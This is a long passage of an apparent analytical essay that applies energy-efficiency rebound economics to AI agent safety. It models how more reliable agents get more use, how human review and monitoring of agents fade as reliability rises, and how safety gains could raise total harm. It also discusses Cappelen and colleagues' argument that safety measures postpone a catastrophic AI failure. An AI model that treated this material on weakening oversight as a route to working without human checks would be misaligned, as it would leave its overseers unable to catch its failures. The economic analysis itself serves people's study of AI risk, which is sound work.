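This works only at the point of purchase. Once a household owns the boiler, what it paid no longer affects how warm it keeps the house. A one-off fee for certifying an agent would similarly discourage companies from adding agents but not from running existing ones longer. A second model that checks every action costs money each time, so it would discourage both.

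If efficiency comes with lower capital costs, the new term changes sign and rebound grows. Computing has long followed this pattern, and subsidies can have the same effect. An AI developer that makes a new model both safer and cheaper should therefore expect more growth in use than one that charges extra for safety.

Time also affects how much people drive. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell cite figures that put the average time cost of American car travel at more than six times the fuel cost. If a more efficient car is also slower, its higher time cost offsets some of the fuel saving, so people drive less than fuel cost alone would predict. Even if the car is just as fast, few people want to spend many more hours driving just because each mile costs less in fuel.

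For agents this brake is weaker, and it can even work in reverse. Safety measures that make an agent wait for a person's approval take time, but a company that trusts its agent enough to stop watching it saves the supervisor's time and avoids losses from failures. The closest energy example is a microwave oven, which saves both energy and time. Dimitropoulos and Sorrell also describe a separate rebound in time, as when people use faster transport to travel farther instead of spending less time travelling. A supervisor who no longer has to check one agent's work could likewise use that time to supervise more agents.

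### What happens to the money saved

Borenstein divides the response to an efficiency gain into two parts. When cars become more fuel-efficient, driving gets cheaper relative to other things, so people drive more and buy less of something else. This is the substitution effect. The income effect is that drivers are also richer, and they spend the extra money on many things, most of which take some energy to produce.

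One worked example is a car upgraded from 25 to 50 miles per gallon for an extra $3,000. Over 15 years and 180,000 miles, the upgrade saves 3,600 gallons of petrol, or 513 million BTU of energy, including the energy used to produce the fuel. The fuel saving is worth about $8,700 in present value, which leaves $5,700 after paying for the upgrade. Making the upgrade and spending the remaining $5,700 together use 56 million BTU, or 11% of the energy saved.

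Borenstein assumes an elasticity of −0.2 for the substitution effect, so halving the fuel cost per mile increases driving by 15%. The extra driving uses 66 million BTU, after subtracting the energy in whatever people give up to pay for it. This offsets another 13% of the energy savings, bringing the total rebound to 24%. Backfire would require more than 185,000 extra miles, which exceeds the distance the car would otherwise have travelled.

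The income effect is small because few things use as much energy per dollar as petrol. An average dollar of American output took about 6,500 BTU to produce, while a dollar of petrol contained about 47,500. Spending a dollar of saved petrol money on average goods therefore adds back around 14% of the energy saved, before counting the cost of the upgrade.

For agents, the corresponding quantity is the expected harm per dollar of whatever a company buys with its savings. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a year, each with an expected harm of one cent, for a total of $100,000. A tenfold cut in the failure rate removes $90,000 of expected harm and saves the company $50,000 in losses and supervision. If the company spends all the savings on other agents that cost five cents per action and also do one cent of expected harm, the million extra actions add back $10,000, a rebound of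 11%, even if the original agents do no more work. If only a tenth of the savings goes to other agents and the rest to things that carry no agent risk, the rebound is about 1%.

Rebound can also be negative. In another of Borenstein's examples, a household with a more efficient gas furnace turns up the heating and stops using an electric space heater, which may have used more energy per dollar. If companies move work from old, unreliable agents to a safer one, total harm could likewise fall more than in a forecast based on the safer agent alone.

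### Effects on the wider economy

Gillingham and colleagues distinguish four channels of rebound. Direct rebound is greater use of the more efficient product, and indirect rebound comes from spending the savings on other things. The third channel is energy prices. If American cars need less oil, the world price of oil falls and people elsewhere use more. The fourth is economic growth, for example when efficient production draws investment into energy-intensive industries, or when engineers use lighter aircraft materials in cars.

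The strength of the price channel depends on how buyers and producers respond to price. For a small fall in demand, and treating both elasticities as positive numbers, it works out as

price rebound ≈ demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, the formula gives 29%, close to the 30% that Borenstein calculates for oil. If producers respond less to price, with a supply elasticity of 0.2, it gives 67%. The result stays below 100% as long as producers supply less at a lower price, so this channel cannot cause backfire by itself.

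Nobody buys failures in a market, so this channel has no exact counterpart for agents. The nearest thing is probably the market for people who can check agents' work. If some companies need fewer reviewers, others can hire them for less and may deploy agents they couldn't previously afford to supervise. The growth channel is easier to apply to agents. A checking method developed for coding agents might make agents practical in accounting, and the harm from that new use would count towards rebound if it would not have happened otherwise.

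Gillingham and colleagues also distinguish a costless improvement, which makes a product more efficient without changing anything else, from one that a policy imposes. The imposed improvement may also make the product more expensive, slower or different in other ways, and people respond to the efficiency gain and these other changes together.

For an agent, a costless improvement might be a better training method that halves the failure rate at the same price and speed. A rule requiring human approval of every payment could also halve the failure rate, but each payment would take longer and cost more. If volume fell by 10% as a result, harm would fall by 55% instead of the forecast 50%, which is a rebound of −10%.

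Policies can also have the opposite result. A Mexican programme gave households cash and cheap loans to replace old appliances. Electricity use fell by only 7% after households replaced their refrigerators, and it rose after they replaced their air conditioners. The new appliances offered better service as well as greater efficiency, and the payments left households with more money. This looks a lot like the release of a new AI model that is safer but also more capable and cheaper. Such a release could raise total harm even if the safety gain alone would have lowered it. Conversely, a costly safety rule could lower harm partly by reducing use, so a fall in harm after such a rule wouldn't show that a free safety gain of the same size would work as well.

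### How much of the saving people take back

Gillingham and colleagues looked for studies of the direct effect that seriously tried to separate causation from correlation. Most of the studies they chose cover driving or household electricity over the short or medium run. They trust long-run estimates less because these usually compare different households at one point in time or rely on strong assumptions about how slowly people adjust.

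Chitnis and Sorrell (2015), in *Living up to expectations*, estimated how British households change their spending on 12 kinds of goods and services when energy becomes cheaper, then added up the greenhouse gas emissions from each. Most of the rebound came from households using more of the energy service that had become cheaper, mainly through the substitution effect. Studies that cover only how people spend extra income omit this effect.

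Other researchers try to estimate the rebound across the whole economy. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviews 33 such studies, 21 of which use computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how producers, consumers and prices adjust together after a change. Bruns and colleagues instead estimate the rebound from American data on energy use, energy prices and national output.

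| Source | What the estimate covers | Rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Gillingham and colleagues | Direct, short and medium run | 5–40%, mostly 5–25% |
| Borenstein (2015) | Cars and lighting, substitution and income effects | roughly 10–40% |
| Chitnis and Sorrell | UK household emissions, direct and indirect | 46% vehicle fuel, 53% electricity, 63% gas |
| Gillingham and colleagues | All channels, the authors' judgement | seldom above 60% |
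| Brockway and colleagues | Whole economy, 33 studies | 50% or more in most |
| Bruns and colleagues | Whole US economy after four years | about 100% |

In 2014, Gillingham and colleagues concluded that the evidence gave little support for backfire. Later estimates don't overturn this conclusion, but they imply that much less of the saving remains. At a rebound of 100%, an efficiency gain saves nothing in the long run, and an estimate of about 100% doesn't show whether the true value is above or below that threshold.

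Part of the gap comes from scope. A study of how far people drive holds incomes and energy prices fixed, while an economy-wide study lets both change. The studies also cover different kinds of efficiency gain. Most of the direct estimates concern households, whereas two-thirds of the simulations that Brockway and colleagues list model gains by producers, who can expand output and exports when their costs fall. Nearly all these simulations assume the gain costs nothing, and only one includes the capital cost of efficiency in its main estimate.

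The simulations are also very sensitive to their assumptions. One for Spain has a baseline rebound of 87%, but its results range from 15% to 230% depending on the assumptions. Two similar studies found rebounds of about 30% for the UK and more than 130% for Scotland, largely because Scotland exports much more of its electricity. Brockway and colleagues are reassured that studies with different methods broadly agree. Gillingham and colleagues think modellers can get almost any answer by choosing suitable assumptions, and that argument still applies to most newer simulations.

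It applies less to Bruns and colleagues, who don't assume how easily producers can replace energy with other inputs. Their statistical model splits changes in energy use into those that come from output, those from energy prices, and a remainder, which they treat as changes in efficiency. They then follow energy use after a sudden fall in the remainder. In one version using monthly data from 1992 to 2016, 78% of the initial saving has disappeared after one year, 94% after two and all of it after four. With quarterly data going back to 1973, the estimated loss after four years is 116% of the initial saving, with a 90% confidence interval from 81% to 138%.

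The 100% estimate is credible but not settled, mainly because the remainder can include any drop in energy use that output and prices don't explain. If such a drop was temporary, energy use would return to normal by itself, and the method would count that return as rebound. Adding industrial production and the mix of energy sources to the model changes the long-run results little, which helps, but these can't account for every temporary influence. The method can also underestimate rebound, because it misses any that happens at the same moment as the efficiency gain.

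None of these percentages carries over directly to agents. The direct studies cover activities like driving and washing clothes, and people want only so much of either. A safer AI model reaches many companies at once and may cost them nothing extra, which is closer to the free gains for producers in the economy-wide studies. Low rebound in research on cars is therefore weak evidence that rebound from safer agents will be low.

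### Where the comparison with fuel fails

A driver pays for all the fuel the car burns, but a company that deploys an AI agent may bear only a small part of the harm the agent does. If the agent sends customers' private details to the wrong people, for example, much of the damage falls on the customers. Halving such failures halves the harm but saves the company only half of its own share of the losses, so the company has less incentive to use the agent more than it would if it bore all the losses.

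Borenstein describes a similar case in housing. A landlord who doesn't pay the electricity bill may install a cheap, inefficient refrigerator. If a regulation forces the landlord to buy an efficient one, the landlord has no reason to buy a larger one as well, because the savings go to the tenant. More generally, the people an efficiency standard affects often pay little attention to energy costs, so the average response in the market overstates theirs.

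By this logic, a deployer that bears little of the harm has little reason to pay for safety, and little reason to use more agents if a law requires them to be safer. But unlike a landlord, who gains nothing from a tenant's lower bill, a deployer usually gains something from a more reliable agent. Some improvements that prevent harm to others also prevent botched work that the deployer would have to redo, and they may let it employ fewer supervisors. Its use of agents could then grow considerably even if it had never paid for any of the harm to others.

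Drivers can also see their fuel consumption on a gauge or a bill. A company whose agent fails harmfully once in 100,000 actions may go for months without noticing a failure, and it may not notice if the rate falls to one in a million. How much it uses the agent then depends on what the developer tells it, published test results and its own impression of the agent. An agent that makes fewer visible mistakes could therefore be given more work even if the rare failures that cause most of the harm are as frequent as before.

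## Why more reliable agents are used more

A company that hands work to an AI agent pays to run the agent and pays for at least part of the damage when it fails. A more reliable agent lowers the cost of failures, so more work becomes worth handing over. How much more depends on how large the failure losses are compared with everything else the company pays, so ε can be calculated instead of assumed.

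### Failures as part of the price

Leaving supervision aside for now, the full cost per action is

c + b × p × s

where c is the running cost and b is the share of failure losses that falls on the deployer. Economists use the same sum for dangerous products. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, adds a product's price, its safety costs and the expected cost of injuries to get its full price, and assumes that well-informed consumers base their purchases on the total. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, include a similar term, the chance of failure times its cost, in the expected cost of giving a task to an AI agent.

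In Alpay and Alpay's model, an agent eventually takes over every task on which it offers a net gain. A lower full cost therefore adds tasks that were not worth giving to an agent before. If four times as many tasks are worth at least $1 as are worth at least $2, cutting the full cost from $2 to $1 quadruples use. The price elasticity of demand, η (written here as a positive number), is then 2, so a 1% fall in full cost raises use by about 2%.

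A 1% gain in reliability reduces failure losses by about 1% and leaves the running cost alone. Full cost falls by 1% times the share of failure losses in it, so

ε = η × (b × p × s) / (c + b × p × s)

For example, when an action costs $1 to run and $1 in expected losses, a 1% gain in reliability lowers its full cost by 0.5%. If η is 2, volume then rises by 1%, which cancels the gain.

If severity doesn't change, backfire requires ε above one. Failure losses are always less than the whole of full cost, so η must be above one too, and the share of failure losses must exceed 1/η. Solving for the failure rate, a safety gain backfires only while

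p > c / (b × s × (η − 1))

Below that rate, failures account for so little of the cost that making them rarer changes few decisions. The table shows this for a running cost of $1, damage of $10,000 per failure, a deployer that bears all of that damage, η = 2, and a starting volume of 1 million actions.

| Failure rate | Full cost per action | Share of failure losses | ε | Actions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
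| 1 in 1,000 | $11.00 | 91% | 1.82 | 1 million | $10.0 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 30.3 million | $30.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.10 | 9% | 0.18 | 100 million | $10.0 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.01 | 1% | 0.02 | 118.6 million | $1.2 million |

The first tenfold improvement in safety triples total harm, the second brings it back to where it started, and the third cuts it by 88%. After the first two, agents do a hundred times as much work with the same total harm. Deployers are much better off, but anyone who hoped for less harm has gained nothing.

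The turning point in this example is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With η at 1.5 it would be 1 in 5,000, and with η at 3 it would be 1 in 20,000. It is also proportional to the running cost, so if an action cost 10 cents to run instead of $1, safety gains would keep backfiring until the failure rate reached 1 in 100,000. If running costs fall as fast as failure rates, failure losses remain the same share of total cost and ε doesn't change. Cheaper models therefore increase volume directly and also make it respond more strongly to each later safety gain.

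In the first section's example, the expected loss was one cent per action. If running an action also costs one cent and the deployer bears the whole loss, ε is half of η, so backfire occurs only if η is above 2. If running the action costs nine cents instead, η must be above 10.

A constant η is a strong assumption when volume grows a hundredfold. If η falls as companies run out of tasks to hand over, harm peaks at a higher failure rate than the formula predicts.

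ε is lower when deployers bear a smaller share of the costs of harm, and insurance can have the same effect. Geistfeld observes that people with full health insurance have no reason to consider injury costs when they choose products, since their premiums seldom depend on what they buy. Similarly, a deployer whose premium doesn't depend on its agents' record would respond only to the other savings from reliability, mainly in supervision.

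### When companies stop checking

Many deployers pay people to check what agents do. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) assigns a higher cost to decisions an agent passes to a person than to those it makes alone, and adds a penalty for errors. Letting the agent make more decisions alone saves the cost of passing them to a person but exposes the deployer to more errors.

Add a reviewer to the example in the table. Checking an action costs $2 and catches nine failures in ten. Since a caught failure counts as zero damage, review lowers average severity from $10,000 to $1,000. The full cost per action is

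- with review: $1 + $2 + p × $1,000
- without review: $1 + p × $10,000

Review is worth its cost as long as it prevents more than $2 of expected damage per action, which it does at any failure rate above 1 in 4,500. At exactly that rate, an action costs $3.22 with or without review. A company that stops reviewing there saves nothing, so it has no reason to use the agent more. Harm still rises tenfold at once, because nobody catches the failures any more, and the severity elasticity τ is very large at this point. The failure rate would have to fall another hundredfold, to about 1 in 450,000, before total harm returned to its level just before the change.

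Few companies know their agents' failure rates well enough to stop checking at the cheapest moment. A cautious one might keep checking until the agent has a long record, or until an insurer or a manager agrees to let it run alone. If the company in the example waits until the failure rate reaches 1 in 10,000 to stop checking, its full cost drops at once from $3.10 to $2.00. Volume rises 2.4-fold and damage per failure rises tenfold, so harm rises 24-fold.

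ε varies just as sharply. Shortly before the change, failures make up only 10 cents of the $3.10, so ε is about 0.06. It is huge at the threshold and 1 immediately afterwards, then declines as failures become rarer still. A study of the company while it was still checking everything would have found almost no rebound.

A shortage of reviewers makes the jump in volume larger when a company stops requiring approval for every action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more code. If every action needs approval and the company can't find more reviewers, volume can't grow however reliable the agent becomes. When the company drops the requirement, volume rises to meet all the demand that had built up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the pressure to drop the requirement is growing, because automation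 keeps getting cheaper while the experts who can check the results remain scarce.

Companies differ in their costs and their caution, so total volume across the economy should rise more smoothly than volume at any one company. The total would still rise in visible steps if many companies used the same model or if an insurer or regulator set a common standard for unsupervised use.

Checking can also fade without anyone deciding to end it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes the rational choice, even for someone who means to be careful. Paying reviewers for accurate results won't necessarily help. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) finds that when workers correct an AI system's output and are paid only for the accuracy of the final result, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without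 limit as the system improves.

To see why, take a reviewer for whom a careful check costs 50 cents' worth of effort and raises the chance of catching an error from zero to 80%. A bonus for a correct result rewards that effort only when the AI has made an error, so the bonus must be at least

$0.50 / (0.8 × p)

That is $62.50 per action if the AI errs once in 100 actions, and $6,250 if it errs once in 10,000. An employer could avoid this, for example, by paying reviewers based on the share of deliberately planted errors they find.

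Less effort can even make the final result worse than it was with a less reliable AI. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model a user who must decide how much effort to put into a task before learning whether the AI has done its part. In their simplest case, each unit of effort costs γ and adds β to the value of the result until the task is complete. Effort that duplicates the AI's work is useful only if the AI fails. If the AI works with probability q, that effort is worth (1 − q) × β per unit, and the user stops making it once

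q > 1 − γ/β

With β at 1 and γ at 0.1, the threshold is 90%. Suppose the AI can do the whole task when it works, and the user has no relevant skill but can still complete the task through effort. Up to 90% reliability, the user does all the work anyway, so the result is always complete. At 91%, the user does nothing, so an improvement of one percentage point in the AI raises the failure rate of the user and AI together from zero to 9%.

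The sudden drop in effort comes from the simple production function, in which effort is equally useful until the task is done and useless afterwards. With other functions, effort can fall gradually. The result also depends heavily on the user's inability to react, because a user who could see that the AI had failed and step in would avoid the loss. Aouad and colleagues model the value of output, not damage to others, but the threshold follows the same logic as the one for review. People stop guarding against a failure when its probability times the loss it would cause falls below the effort of guarding against it.

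### Longer tasks

People can also respond to a more reliable agent by giving it longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, studied how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 mostly technical tasks and measured each task's length by how long it takes humans. Ord found that a model with a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fit the results about as well as METR's more complicated curve.

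An agent of this kind has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Halving its failure rate doubles the length of the tasks it can complete at any given success rate. METR's results fit this reasonably well. The task length at which the best agents succeeded half the time doubled every 212 days, and the length at which they succeeded 80% of the time doubled every 213 days.

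Now consider a user who will accept a certain success rate and gives the agent the longest tasks that meet it. As the first section showed for a 50% success rate, the number of actions in such a task, n, is inversely proportional to the failure rate p when p is small:

n × p ≈ ln(1 / success rate)

For a success rate of 90%, the right-hand side is about 0.105, which allows 105 actions per task if the agent fails once in 1,000 actions and about 1,050 if it fails once in 10,000. Each action is ten times safer, but each task contains ten times as many actions, so one task in ten still fails. If the user hands over as many tasks as before, volume grows in proportion to reliability, so task length alone gives an ε of one. Any further response, such as running more agents or checking them less, would make the safety gain backfire, as would greater damage per failure in longer tasks.

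Holding the success rate fixed can be a sensible policy. Suppose a finished task is worth $2 per action, an unfinished one is worth nothing, and each action costs $1. A user then makes the most money per task when the task takes n ≈ 0.315/p actions, where p is the failure rate per action. At that length the success rate is about 73%, whatever p is.

The weaker assumption is that the number of tasks stays the same. A company might replace ten one-hour tasks with one ten-hour task. The agent would then do the same amount of work, and ε would be zero. ε is one when the longer tasks are additional work that people used to do themselves or left undone. When longer tasks partly replace shorter ones, this response alone gives an ε between zero and one.

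The argument might also seem to depend on Ord's constant failure rate, which later analyses have challenged. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here t is the length of the task and λ sets the scale. The chance of failing in the next minute is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated a κ of 0.6–0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. METR's curve fitted the data about as well as this one, and each curve fitted better for seven of the models.

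Ord changed his mind because of this analysis, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he accepts that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task. But κ hardly changed as models improved, and nearly all the progress came through λ, which is enough to preserve the argument about task length. If λ grows tenfold while κ stays the same, the longest task at any fixed success rate also becomes ten times longer, and failures per task remain constant.

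A κ below 1 complicates measurement. With κ at 0.6, a tenfold rise in λ reduces failures on a short test of fixed length only about fourfold. If users' tasks also became ten times longer, the number of failures per task would stay the same, but someone who measured reliability on the short test would calculate an elasticity of 1.67 and wrongly conclude that the gain had backfired. The failure rate p therefore has to be measured on the tasks that people actually give to agents.

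The shape of the curve also matters for anyone who needs high reliability. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 99% of nine-minute tasks if its failure rate were constant. With κ at 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 30 seconds. Ord regards estimates at this level as deeply uncertain, because the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data similarly well but their estimates differ about 20-fold at 99%.

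Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of METR's or Hamilton's type, however precisely measured, can't establish that failure rates fall during a task, or even rule out that they rise within every task. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, so averaging over easy and hard ones would produce a curve that looks like a declining failure rate even if the rate were constant within each task.

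Zhao then tested whether the same steps become harder when they are part of a longer task. The task was a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. In the first experiment, the small open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, and in 72% when it continued to step 48. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, did about 32 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task continued to step 96. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

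The tasks were artificial and the models small, but the result suggests that users may not be able to lengthen tasks in proportion to reliability. If doubling a task's length also doubled the failure rate of each step, an agent that became four times as reliable at any given length could take on tasks only twice as long, and each action would be only twice as safe in practice. Users who held their success rate fixed would still see as many failures per task as before. The dispute over the curve therefore affects how much longer tasks become, but not the conclusion that longer tasks cancel the whole safety gain for these users if the number of tasks stays constant.

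### Noticed failures and harmful failures

Ord and METR count failures to finish a task, which users generally notice. But an agent can complete a task and still send a customer's medical details to the wrong address. If people decide how much to use agents based on the failures they notice, the condition for harm to rise needs another term.

Define noticed reliability as the average number of actions between failures that the deployer notices. Say that a 1% gain in noticed reliability raises volume by ε percent and lowers the rate of harmful failures by φ percent. With severity fixed,

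percentage change in H = ε − φ

Harm rises when ε exceeds φ. When noticed and harmful failures fall at the same rate, φ equals one, which is the earlier threshold.

Harm can rise even if usage responds fairly weakly to reliability. With ε at 0.5 and φ at 0.3, a tenfold gain in noticed reliability raises volume 3.2-fold but only halves the rate of harmful failures, so harm rises by 58%. If the developer has fixed only crashes and formatting errors, φ is zero and harm grows as fast as volume. If harmful failures fall faster than noticed ones, φ is above one and harm falls even with an ε of one.

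Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency*, derive a condition of the same form for companies whose products can injure bystanders. A small increase in safety effort reduces a company's total liability to bystanders only if it lowers liability per unit by a larger percentage than it raises output. Their condition concerns what the company pays, whereas H covers all the damage.

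Ordinary product development could easily produce a low φ. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that user feedback and acceptance rates measure what people will tolerate, which may differ from what they wanted the agent to do. A developer who relies on such feedback will tend to fix annoying failures first. Harmful failures that users never see will become rarer only if they happen to have the same causes as the annoying ones.

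Some safety measures instead make noticed failures more common. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then passes the paperwork to the letting agency's agent, which demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor stops the transaction. The user's data stay private, but the deposit is gone and the application is incomplete. After a few such failures, the user may stop using the assistant. The monitor would then reduce data leaks both by blocking some of them and by discouraging use, although the lost deposits also count as harm.

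A safety gain causes no rebound in use if users don't notice it. If a developer halves the rate of undetected data leaks and users see no difference, they use the agent as much as before, and the harm from leaks halves.

Whether deployers notice a gain in reliability depends partly on their size. Geistfeld points out that consumers could take a long time to learn from experience that a product's risk of injury had doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A company whose agent takes 10,000 actions has a 37% chance of seeing no failures if the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a 61% chance if it is 1 in 20,000, so a clean record is weak evidence of which rate it has. A company with 10 million actions would expect 1,000 failures at the first rate and 500 at the second, so it could easily tell the rates apart if the failures leave some trace.

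Small deployers therefore have to rely on what they are told about safety. If they believe it, announcing a safety gain increases rebound, and exaggerating the gain adds more volume without a further fall in the failure rate to offset it. But developers have little commercial reason to pay for improvements that nobody notices. Geistfeld argues that, for products in general, buyers who can't tell which product is safer won't pay extra for it, so manufacturers have no incentive to bear the cost of making it.

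## When failures do more damage or strike together

Most of the calculations so far have treated the average damage per failure, s, as a fixed sum. In practice it depends on whether anyone stops a failure in time and on what the agent was working on. If h is the chance that a failure takes effect before anyone stops it, and d is the average damage when it does, then

s = h × d

The severity elasticity τ is the sum of the elasticities of h and d with respect to reliability. Checking a trusted agent less raises h, and giving it more important work raises d.

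### Failures that nobody stops

Srivastava and Sah make the same split in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They write the expected loss per decision as

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

where F is a failure, H is harm, S is the size of the loss and A is the level of automation, between 0 and 1. The terms match p, h and d. If every failure that takes effect does harm, the middle term is the chance that the system carries out a failed decision. A company can lower that chance with approval rules, faster detection or an off switch.

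The elasticity of expected loss with respect to automation is the elasticity of h. The paper's worked example uses an imaginary lender with 1,000 applications a month, a 3% failure rate and $50,000 of damage per failure that gets through. With automation at 0.9, 85% of failures get through and the lender expects to lose $1.275 million a month. With automation at 0.1, reviewers stop all but 15% of failures and the expected loss is $225,000 a month. Between those two points the elasticity averages about 0.79.

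The formula does not include volume, and the lender handles 1,000 applications in both cases. If a better model cut the failure rate from 3% to 1%, and the lender responded by switching to light review and handling twice as many applications, monthly losses would rise from $225,000 to $850,000.

Srivastava and Sah assume that the level of automation doesn't change the failure rate. They admit this could be wrong, for instance if companies test highly automated systems more or less carefully than others. Their case study is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software in August 2012. High automation may have discouraged testing there. They also infer from the loss a 98% chance of failure per software release, but we can't tell from one disaster how many similar releases would have gone well.

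The assumption also fails if companies give more freedom to agents that have proved reliable. Suppose half of all actions come from agents that fail 3% of the time and whose reviewers let 15% of failures through. The other half come from agents that fail 0.1% of the time and whose reviewers let 85% through. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average h suggests that 0.78% of actions do harm. The true figure is 0.27%, because the agents that people watch least also fail least.

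### Higher-stakes work

Srivastava and Sah leave open whether more automated systems end up with higher-stakes work, but safety gains could lead to that. In a simple model, each task is worth $1 to a company, which bears the whole loss if the agent fails. The company hands over a task when the failure rate times the task's stakes is below $1. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the agent gets tasks with stakes below $100. At 1 in 1,000, that limit rises to $1,000.

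What happens to total harm depends on how many tasks there are at each level. Suppose stakes start at $10 and tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of stakes, so that there are as many between $10 and $100 as between $100 and $1,000. With g tasks per unit of the natural logarithm, and w for the value of a task,

H = g × (w − p × $10)

As p falls, harm levels off at g × w. Each tenfold safety gain removes nine-tenths of the harm from the tasks the agent already had, but the new tasks add that much back. The table assumes 1 million tasks with stakes between $10 and $100. In one of the other two columns, each higher tenfold range of stakes has half as many tasks as the range below it, and in the other it has twice as many.

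| Failure rate | Highest stakes | Harm, even spread | Harm, half as many | Harm, twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $391,000 | $345,000 | $440,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $430,000 | $207,000 | $923,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $434,000 | $107,000 | $1,851,000 |

In general, if the density of tasks is proportional to stakes raised to the power a, with a above −1, then ε + τ approaches 1 + a. Whether harm rises or falls therefore depends on the sign of a.

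With an even spread, the first tenfold gain in safety raises harm by 10%. The number of tasks only doubles, so harm would fall by 80% if the average damage per failure stayed the same, but that average rises from $39 to $215. Counting actions alone would miss this increase in damage.

The model's weakest assumption is that every task is worth the same. High-stakes work usually pays better. If a task's value grows with the square root of its stakes, a tenfold safety gain lets the agent take on tasks with stakes a hundred times higher, and harm rises about tenfold, even when there is an even spread of tasks. If value grows in proportion to stakes, all tasks become worth handing over at the same failure rate, and every later safety gain lowers harm. Safety gains also lower harm once agents already do the highest-stakes work.

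A company that bears a tenth of the losses would accept stakes ten times higher at any failure rate. With an even spread, harm would settle at about $4.3 million instead of $434,000, and the riskiest tasks would each cause $10 of expected damage for every $1 of value.

The worst failures seem to be getting worse. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) observe that the most serious incidents escalated from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. They think abilities are improving faster than reliability. This escalation is weak evidence about τ, because the worst of a million incidents will usually be worse than the worst of a thousand even if the average stays the same.

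### Failing later, with more power

A more radical argument holds that safety measures only postpone failure until an AI system can do more damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare this to helping a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk helps her climb higher, so her fall may kill her instead of breaking a few bones. Their argument has four premises:

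- A safety failure will certainly happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four claims are true, nobody should make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the conclusion seems so implausible. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because those measures don't obviously make the technology more dangerous over time.

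The argument is about the first failure, but H counts every failure. Suppose a system passes through three stages in which a failure would cost $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, with the same chance of failure at each stage.

| Chance of failure per stage | Expected harm if the first failure ends the climb | Expected harm if the climb goes on |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.7 million | $99.9 million |
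| 50% | $15.5 million | $55.5 million |
| 25% | $16.2 million | $27.8 million |
| 10% | $9.1 million | $11.1 million |
| 1% | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |

If the first failure ends development, making a very unsafe system somewhat safer does increase harm, because the system is more likely to reach the dangerous stages. Harm peaks when the chance of failure is about 35%, then falls as the system becomes likely to get through all three stages. If development continues after a failure, every safety gain lowers harm. The argument therefore holds only if a failure stops or greatly slows the growth of AI, and if development lasts long enough that a failure is certain. A catastrophe that killed everyone would meet the first condition, but a small failure such as a mishandled refund would not.

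In reply to a related objection, Cappelen and colleagues argue that if they are right about one climb, they are right about every climb. But safer climbs last longer, so there are fewer falls per year. If damage grows in proportion to the time between failures, a $10 million failure every 10 years and a $20 million failure every 20 years both average $1 million a year. Safety raises the yearly average only if damage grows faster than the time between failures, which means a τ above one when volume is fixed.

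They also concede that the first failure can be the wrong thing to focus on. If a terrorist will blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village, you should save it, even though the first attack will then be bigger. They answer that AI may differ because AI that seems safe attracts funding, which could bring the final disaster forward. Whether this rebound happens depends on how strongly investment responds to safety.

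Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve faster than danger grows, as it must if optimists are right that failure is not certain. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. Near-perfect safety also requires ever finer control, like hitting a shrinking bullseye, while causing damage requires no such precision. Even if safety and danger stay balanced on average, a brief lapse does more damage the later it comes. These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but they are analogies and don't show how fast safety improves or danger grows.

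Another reply is to limit the damage from failures, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, and they accept that fixing handles to the mountain could be a great idea, since handles both prevent and slow falls. But they worry that such measures may spread out the timing of failures, which raises the average damage if damage accelerates over time. If the damage from a failure, in millions of dollars, is the square of the year in which it happens, a certain failure in year 5 costs $25 million, but an even chance of failing in year 1 or year 9 costs $41 million on average.

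A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety* objects that the climbing example poorly fits the main safety measure people argue for, a pause or halt. This is a good objection because the third premise doesn't apply to a pause, which stops the climb instead of supplying chalk.

### At least one catastrophe

For the worst failures, the number may matter less than whether any happen at all. If actions fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

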